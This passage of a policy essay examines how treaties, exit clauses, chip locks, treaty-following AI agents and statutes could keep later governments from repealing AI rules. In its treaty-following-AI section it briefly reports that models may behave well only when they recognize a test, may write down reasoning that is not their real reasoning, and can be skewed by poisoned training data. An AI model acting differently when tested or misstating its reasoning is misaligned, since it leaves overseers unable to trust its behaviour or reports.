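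Because two institutions had to agree, the cuts were smaller and supporters of regulation got something in return, though the delay still went ahead. The deal left the frontier duties unchanged, perhaps because they had already applied for nine months and covered only a few large companies. The high-risk duties, like Colorado's law, would have affected many ordinary businesses that had not yet begun to comply.

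### Could the convention stop deeper cuts?

The EU ratified the convention eight days after agreeing to delay the high-risk duties. In the declaration recorded in the Treaty Database, it promised to apply the convention to private companies through the AI Act. The European Parliament had consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

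The delay did not break this promise, because the convention was not in force. Even if the convention had been in force, the delay would probably have been lawful. The convention sets no date by which parties must regulate high-risk systems, and the EU's declaration mentions that other EU laws may also contribute. Those laws would include the EU's data protection law.

Once the convention is in force, it is harder to say whether the EU could abolish the high-risk duties altogether. International agreements that the EU has joined bind its institutions and rank above its ordinary legislation, so the Court of Justice can strike down a regulation that conflicts with one. In principle, this protects a treaty more strongly than British or American law does.

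However, the court does this only if the agreement is suited to such a review and the relevant terms are clear and unconditional. In 2008 it refused to test an EU law on pollution from ships against the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, because that convention generally does not give individuals rights they can use against states. The AI convention would face a similar objection, and its phrases such as "where appropriate" are neither clear nor unconditional. Judges might use the convention to interpret an ambiguous part of the AI Act, but would be unlikely to use it to restore a part the legislature had removed.

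The EU also never planned for the convention to add much to its own law. The draft decision to join, reprinted in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2025)265* (2025), provided that the EU would carry out the convention "exclusively through" the AI Act and other relevant EU law. If the legislature narrowed the Act, it would also narrow how the EU carries out the convention. Only a very deep cut, such as repealing the Act without a replacement, would be hard to defend, and other parties could then raise it at their conference.

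The convention would protect the frontier duties even less. These duties deal largely with dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control, which the convention covers only where they affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The duties' best protection is that a majority to repeal them would be hard to assemble in Brussels.

### Declarations from the AI summits

In November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, declared at Bletchley Park in Britain that advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They agreed to study the risks together and develop policies to address them, but did not commit to adopting or keeping any particular rule. The convention's explanatory report lists the Bletchley Declaration among the political declarations that inspired the negotiators.

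At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU went a little further. They planned to identify the thresholds at which a model's capabilities would pose severe risks without adequate safeguards. They meant to do this in time for the Paris summit in February 2025, but the Paris declaration contained no such thresholds.

About 60 countries and organizations, including China, signed the Paris declaration. The United States and Britain refused. Both had changed government since Bletchley, but their reasons differed, so the refusals may not both have been reversals. Vice President JD Vance used his speech at the summit to warn against excessive regulation. The British government refused partly because it thought the declaration did too little. It complained that the text lacked practical detail on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

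The United States and the United Kingdom did not break their Bletchley commitments by refusing to sign the Paris declaration, because each declaration is separate. A new government can leave the process by not signing the next declaration, and return by signing a later one. The United States joined China and dozens of other countries in endorsing the declaration from the New Delhi summit in February 2026, which was also voluntary. The next summit will be in Geneva in 2027.

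Summits have had more lasting effects when they led governments to create institutions. Britain announced its AI Safety Institute around the time of the Bletchley summit, under a Conservative government. Labour kept it after winning the 2024 election and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the same week that it refused to sign the Paris summit declaration. The American institute also survived under a new name. Both institutes depended on domestic budgets and staff, and no declaration required either country to keep its institute.

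### Talks between the United States and China

American and Chinese leaders have made one well-known commitment on AI. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They did not put this in a treaty, and Biden had only two months left in office. The commitment may still last, because neither country's military has much reason to want a machine to make that decision. If it does, that won't be evidence that the agreement restrained anyone, because the leaders chose a commitment their countries had little reason to break.

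Trump and Xi's talks in May, September and November 2026 have not produced an AI treaty, and the dialogue they promised in November concerns nuclear risks.

A future president could abandon such talks without Senate consent or advance notice, and would not lose any agreed Chinese limit by doing so.

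## Designing an AI agreement that later governments keep

Researchers have proposed treaties that would limit AI training, but they disagree about how easily a country should be able to leave. One proposal would make a departing country give up its advanced chips, while another would let it leave in four months and keep them.

### Two ways out of a training limit

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose the stricter terms in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt progress towards AI far more capable than any human. The United States and China would lead the treaty. Members would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for frontier models, and monitor runs above 10^22. Any set of chips more powerful than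 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

The treaty would have no end date. A member could leave only under the "extraordinary events" condition common in arms control, and only after twelve months' notice. During that year, it would have to help the other members confirm that it could no longer build dangerous AI. It would also have to hand over or permanently disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. If it later tried to build superintelligence, members could respond with "protective actions", which include cyber sabotage and military strikes.

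Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these terms go beyond any withdrawal clause they found in earlier treaties. They argue that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, and that one country's departure could set off a race. Ordinary penalties might not be enough, since North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built weapons despite sanctions.

Finke would also allow withdrawal only for extraordinary events, but with four months' notice and no surrender of chips. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the limits and the members would have to agree on them. If they couldn't, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. The model is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed governments to study the problem before they agreed on any limits. Finke would instead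 set the limits first and the conditions for relaxing them later.

Finke based the short notice period on how fast developers can build a data center. If a country outside the treaty obtained enough chips to train a model at the treaty's limit, members would be free to respond by the time that country had built a data center to house the chips.

| | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Unlimited | Five years, with a possible two-year extension |
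| Notice | Twelve months | Four months |
| Condition of leaving | Give up or disable advanced chips | None proposed |
| After leaving | Exposed to sabotage or attack if it pursues superintelligence | No continuing duties proposed |

The two proposals differ mainly in what they assume about countries outside the treaty. Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by the United States and China to keep chips away from outsiders, so they worry most about a member that leaves. Finke assumes that China and the NATO countries join but a capable country stays out, and that members cannot switch off one another's chips. Under those assumptions, members could be stuck in the agreement while the outsider catches up. Without such an outsider, Finke would not recommend a withdrawal clause.

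Both proposals can be tested against an election, though neither is mainly about elections. Suppose the treaty took effect in July 2027 and a president who opposed it took office on 20 January 2029. Under Finke's terms, that president could give notice at once and withdraw by 20 May. The president could also wait and refuse an extension when the five years ended in July 2032, within the same presidential term.

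Under the stricter terms, the president could leave the treaty in January 2030, but without the chips needed to train larger models. A president who wanted to build those models would gain nothing by leaving lawfully, so the realistic choices would be to stay or to break the treaty openly. An open breach would also deny the other members the year of warning that comes with a lawful exit.

The threat of attack would do less to deter an American president than it might seem, because China would take an enormous risk by bombing data centers in a country with nuclear weapons. The threat would put the most pressure on later governments in countries too weak to retaliate. Scher and colleagues base protective actions on the right of self-defense, but many governments reject using that right against a threat that is not imminent.

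A minimum period of membership is a milder way to keep a hostile government in an agreement. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size and number of battleships, and no member could leave before the end of 1936. Japan's navy came to resent the limits, and Japan gave the required two years' notice in December 1934, just in time to leave on the first permitted date. The treaty formally bound Japan for fourteen years, through many changes of government, but was less effective in practice. Finke notes that several members broke at least its spirit, and Japan was already designing larger battleships when it gave notice. Finke's own five-year term would not keep a government in, because members could leave during it.

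### Strength, membership and escape

Terms that burden a hostile successor also burden the government that signs them. A simple extension of the earlier model shows this trade-off. As before, a successor's gain from repeal is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10, and repeal brings a domestic loss of 2. The membership figures are invented.

| Exit cost | Countries that join | Added chance that a rule survives a hostile successor | Rules saved if every member elects one |
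|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 10 percentage points | 1.2 |
| 3 | 8 | 30 percentage points | 2.4 |
| 6 | 3 | 60 percentage points | 1.8 |

The middle treaty saves the most rules, but counting countries can mislead when only a few of them have frontier developers. If the three countries willing to join the treaty that is hardest to leave included the United States and China, that treaty would probably be worth more than one among eight other countries.

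An *escape clause* lets a member of a treaty suspend a duty for a limited time without leaving, which can make a strict treaty easier to accept. The political scientists Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner modeled such clauses in trade agreements in 2001. In their model, governments cannot predict how strongly their industries will demand protection from imports. Under a rigid agreement, a government under unusually strong pressure breaks its promise, and cooperation may collapse. With an escape clause, it can raise tariffs for a while, accept a penalty and then go back to complying.

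The penalty for using an escape clause should be large enough that governments don't use the clause whenever an industry complains, but not so large that they never use it, which would leave the agreement as brittle as before. Rosendorff and Milner found that a well-designed clause makes an agreement easier to reach as well as more durable, because governments are more willing to sign if they have a way to deal with a crisis.

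American steel tariffs show that the threat of retaliation can make a government keep a trade commitment, but doesn't always. In March 2002 George W. Bush imposed tariffs of up to 30% under the World Trade Organization's escape clause. The organization's judges ruled in November 2003 that he had not met the clause's conditions. The EU prepared to retaliate, and Bush lifted the tariffs in December. Trump justified his 2018 steel tariffs on national security grounds instead, and kept them despite the EU's retaliation. Bush had wanted temporary relief and broadly supported the trade system, while Trump objected to much of it.

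Rosendorff and Milner's argument fits a government like Bush's, which wants to cooperate in the long run. A successor that objects to an AI rule in principle would use an escape clause as often as it could, so the clause needs a limit on repeated use. For example, a treaty might let a member suspend pre-release testing for 90 days in an emergency, require it to test the models released in that period afterwards, and bar it from using the clause again for two years. Even a president who used the clause at every opportunity could suspend testing only about 11% of the time.

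Such a clause could also deal with Finke's scenario. If an outsider began to catch up, members could suspend the training limit together while keeping their inspections and testing agencies. A four-month exit clause, by contrast, would let each member abandon the whole agreement.

### Relying less on a successor's goodwill

Exit terms work only if a new government respects them or fears the consequences of ignoring them. Some proposals try to make breaking the agreement physically or administratively difficult.

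#### Shared control of AI chips

Scher and colleagues describe several forms of shared control, though their draft treaty does not require them. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's large chip clusters. Manufacturers could design new chips to stop working unless several countries kept renewing the chips' licenses. Countries could put important clusters in a third country, which could seize them if the owner left the treaty.

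After a breach, a trading partner has to bring a case, win it and impose tariffs, whereas a partner that shared control of chip licenses would only have to stop renewing them. A new president could not override that refusal by signing an order.

But the president would still physically possess the chips. Scher and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough to withstand a determined state, so government engineers might be able to remove the locks. Chips made before the treaty would have no locks and could keep working for years. A country that made its own chips could also stop fitting locks once it decided to leave the treaty. China is trying to replace imported chips, so it would probably come to depend less on licenses from abroad.

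Governments would also find it very hard to win domestic support for shared control. The clusters that train models also run the AI that hospitals, banks and armies use, and a foreign government that could switch them off might threaten to do so in a dispute over trade or Taiwan. Locks that stopped only large training runs would be safer, but the chips would have to distinguish training from ordinary use. Scher and colleagues want governments to develop this technology. Until it is ready, they expect inspectors to need access to the chips, which a government hostile to the agreement could refuse.

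Even perfect locks would protect only some AI rules. They could enforce a limit on training, but they could not make a company publish its safety protocol or an agency read the results of its tests.

#### AI agents that obey a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, proposes building a treaty's limits into the AI agents that governments use. An agent would follow officials' instructions unless doing so would break a designated treaty. Before acting, it would look for relevant terms, weigh possible interpretations and consult the rulings of any tribunal the treaty set up. It would refuse if the risk of a breach was too high.

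Designing AI agents to follow treaties addresses a weakness in ordinary treaties. An official who receives an unlawful order may refuse it or tell a journalist, but an obedient AI agent would do neither. The article cites experiments in which machines complied with requests to cheat far more often than people did. Agents that follow treaties could restore the check that officials provide. They might also reduce the need for intrusive inspections, since partners could examine how the agents were built instead of monitoring everything a government did with them.

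A new government could get around these agents fairly easily. If agents at the US Commerce Department refused to draft an order abolishing tests that a treaty required, officials could write the order themselves, use a different model or switch the agents off. The article's own argument that the state is legally responsible for what its agents do relies partly on the state's power to stop them.

The article also leaves open how such treaties should handle withdrawal. If agents obeyed a treaty only while it was in force, a government could release them by withdrawing. If they kept obeying it afterwards, a new government would have a strong reason to replace them. Developers replace models often anyway, and each new generation would have to be made to follow the treaty.

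Other countries might not notice if a government quietly loosened its agents' limits. *Treaty-Following AI* warns that models can behave well when they recognize a test, and that the reasoning they write down may not be their real reasoning. A government could also try to influence how agents interpret the treaty by filling the internet, and so their training data, with self-serving legal arguments. These agents would therefore be most useful against secret violations by a government that wants to appear compliant, and would do little against a president who openly repeals a rule.

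#### Statutes that start with the treaty

The most conventional option is to pass a domestic statute before joining the treaty. Scher and colleagues' draft requires each member to have an agency that can punish banned research, and to pass any laws needed for this. But a government that ratifies first may lose office before it passes those laws.

A country can pass a domestic law before it ratifies the related treaty, as the United States did with the Genocide Convention. The Senate approved the convention in February 1986 on the condition that the president not complete ratification until Congress had made genocide a federal crime. Congress did so in 1988, and the United States ratified the convention that November. Genocide would still be a federal crime if a president withdrew from the convention.

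An AI statute could take effect on the day the treaty enters into force, which would reassure developers that their foreign rivals faced similar rules. But it should not expire when the treaty does. If Congress wrote that a testing duty applied "while the treaty is in force", a president who could withdraw from the treaty without Congress could also end the duty that way, so the treaty would have made the statute easier to undo. Turkey's law on violence against women outlasted its membership of the Istanbul Convention because the law did not depend on that membership.

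A hostile government could still repeal the statute if it had a majority in the legislature, and it could weaken the enforcing agency even without one. Congress tried to protect the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US financial regulator, by funding it through the Federal Reserve instead of the annual budget. In February 2025 its acting director declined to request the next payment and told staff to stop most work. That July, Congress cut the limit on the bureau's funding by almost half. An AI testing agency might be weakened in the same ways even if its statute and treaty remained in force.

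A statute is the most practical of the three approaches because it needs no new technology and gives no foreign government the power to switch anything off. It also leaves the final decision with elected politicians. This makes it a weaker constraint on later governments, but anyone who doubts that governments should bind their successors will consider that an advantage.

### The case against binding successors

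One argument against lock-in is that voters should be able to change policy. Early AI rules will also often be mistaken or soon out of date, and a treaty can preserve a weak rule as easily as a strong one. Foreign limits may also provoke a backlash against rules that people would otherwise accept. If all this is true, a government should leave its successors free to change the rules.

#### Voters should be able to change policy

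Thomas Jefferson made a radical version of this argument in a 1789 letter to James Madison. He thought that no generation had the right to bind the next, and that every law should expire after 19 years. Madison replied that some decisions, such as taking on the debts of the American Revolution, benefit later generations, so it is fair to ask them to share the cost.

Uncertainty about what counts as safe strengthens the democratic objection. In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) point out that people disagree about how AI should behave even within one country. They ask who would decide what "safe" or "fair" means in a treaty, and worry that other countries might press Americans to give up some free speech protections. American courts would not enforce a treaty that violated the Constitution, which answers part of the worry but doesn't settle who would define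 those terms.

The democratic objection to binding later governments is stronger for some forms of lock-in than for others. A treaty that allows withdrawal on a year's notice delays the voters' choice, but a new government can still withdraw early in its term. A chip lock under foreign control gives another country a veto over that choice, which is much harder to defend. A treaty that the legislature approved also has a better claim to bind later governments than one a president joined alone.

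Repeal can limit later voters too. If a government abolishes testing and a developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model, no later election can recall the copies. This is a good reason to slow some repeals. But limits on AI can also cause permanent losses, since a patient may die before a delayed treatment is developed. The argument for slowing repeal is therefore stronger for a month of required testing than for a ban on training that could last decades.

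#### Early rules may be wrong

Experts disagree widely about how much training computation should bring a model under regulation. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals with thresholds ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 operations. The highest is 10,000 times the lowest, so at least some of them must be far from the right threshold.

A computation threshold that is right at first will soon become outdated if it stays fixed. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer who needed 10^25 operations to reach that level at the start of a four-year presidential term would need only 1/81 as many by the end, or about 1.2 × 10^23, which is far below a threshold still set at 10^25.

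Testing methods are immature as well. According to Scholefield and colleagues, the British government's AI institute has said that its tests cannot certify a model as safe. A treaty that requires particular tests could force agencies to keep running them after better ones exist.

These facts are a strong reason not to put numbers and test procedures in a treaty that is hard to change, but a weaker reason to leave out a general duty to test. Governments will probably still benefit next year from knowing about the most capable models.

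A mistaken limit would do the most harm if rivals ignored it. McBride and Thierer think rivals would ignore it, because governments cheat when their security is at stake. They conclude that the United States should accept no binding limits on its AI industry. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. In a companion article, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they add that outsiders can verify and audit limits on frontier development. If Martin and Kelly are wrong about verification, a country that obeyed a training limit could fall far behind one that cheated, though a testing rule carries much less of this risk.

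#### A weak rule can be locked in too

A treaty makes a rule harder to tighten as well as to loosen. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, amendments would need a consensus of the governing council, whose first members would be the United States and China. Scher and colleagues see this as protection against short-term pressure to relax the limits. But either country could also block stricter limits, even if new evidence showed that the existing ones were too loose.

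Companies might support a weak treaty for this reason. If an agreement set a standard of 10 days of testing and barred members from requiring more, a later government that wanted 60 days would be in the same position as a government that wants to demand source code under USMCA.

Negotiators can avoid much of this problem by making the treaty's requirements a minimum and stating that any member may go further. Governments could still point to a weak minimum as proof that they had done enough, but it would not legally prevent a government from adopting stricter rules.

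#### Foreign limits can provoke a backlash

Britain's dispute over votes for prisoners shows how this can happen. In 2005 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain's blanket ban on convicted prisoners voting was unlawful. In 2011 the House of Commons voted by 234 to 22 to keep the ban. Many members objected as much to foreign judges deciding the question as to prisoners voting. The dispute ended in 2018 after Britain made minor changes that let a few prisoners vote, including some on temporary release.

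An American politician could easily run a similar campaign against an AI treaty. McBride and Thierer already say other countries are working together to "hamstring" American AI. A president elected on that message might repeal testing rules that would have attracted little attention as ordinary domestic law.

But the British case doesn't show that outside limits always backfire. The ban was older than the ruling and already popular, and Britain remained in the court. The backlash came when judges tried to change a domestic policy, whereas a lock-in treaty would require a country to keep a policy its own legislature had adopted. That should cause less resentment, especially if domestic officials enforce the rule and foreign governments have no part in individual decisions.

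The objections are strongest against treaties that fix technical details, give foreign governments direct control or offer no practical way out. They do not rule out a treaty that slows the repeal of a basic duty, but they suggest separating the parts of an AI rule that should last from the parts that have to change.

### Fixed duties, adjustable thresholds

A treaty could require every member to test frontier models and maintain a competent testing agency, while leaving the definition of a frontier model open to revision. The EU's AI Act already lets the Commission update its computation threshold, and Biden's order gave that job to the Commerce Department. Scholefield and colleagues propose an international network of safety institutes that could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. They also found one proposal for members to review the threshold at least once a year and another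 to revise it as often as every couple of months.

This arrangement answers much of the objection about outdated rules, but it gives a hostile government an obvious target. Suppose a treaty required tests of all models above a threshold that each member could set for itself. A new president could raise the American threshold from 10^26 operations to 10^30. The duty to test would remain, but there would be no models to test. Protection therefore depends on who can change the number:

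| Who sets the threshold | What a hostile government could do |
|---|---|
| Each country | Raise it until it covers no models |
| All members by consensus | Block every update and let the number go out of date |
| A technical body, subject to a veto by leading members | Veto updates, if it is a leading member |
| Two thirds of members | Lose the vote, then comply, break the treaty or leave |

Scher and colleagues chose the technical body with a veto. That would let experts respond quickly as long as the United States and China agreed, but a hostile government in either country could block them.

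The Montreal Protocol offers a precedent for majority voting. If members cannot reach consensus, two thirds of those voting, including majorities of both developed and developing countries, can adjust the limits on gases the treaty already covers. The new limits bind all members about six months after formal notice, without further ratification. Members have used this procedure several times to phase out gases faster. Adding a new group of gases, as the Kigali Amendment did, requires an amendment that each country ratifies separately. An AI treaty could likewise let a majority adjust thresholds but require ratification for new duties.

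The United States might refuse to let other countries outvote it on AI. As a compromise, the treaty could let a majority lower the threshold by only a limited amount, such as two thirds a year, which would roughly match how fast the computation developers need is falling. Raising the threshold could require a larger majority, so that a few new governments could not raise it so high that the rule covered almost nothing. Raising it should still be possible, because a threshold that only fell could eventually cover harmless models and waste the agency's time.

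Even a vote that binds the United States internationally might not change American law. An environmental group argued that the US government had allowed more use of methyl bromide, a pesticide, than the Montreal Protocol's members had permitted. In 2006 a federal appeals court ruled that the members' decisions were not law that American judges could enforce. The case was about exemptions, not the adjustment procedure, but a court might treat a new AI threshold the same way.

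Congress could reduce this problem by writing a schedule for lowering the threshold into the statute that implements the treaty. The threshold might fall by two thirds each year unless the testing agency published evidence for a different number and took public comments. A hostile administration could still stop enforcing the rule or try to change the schedule, but it could not let the threshold go out of date by doing nothing.
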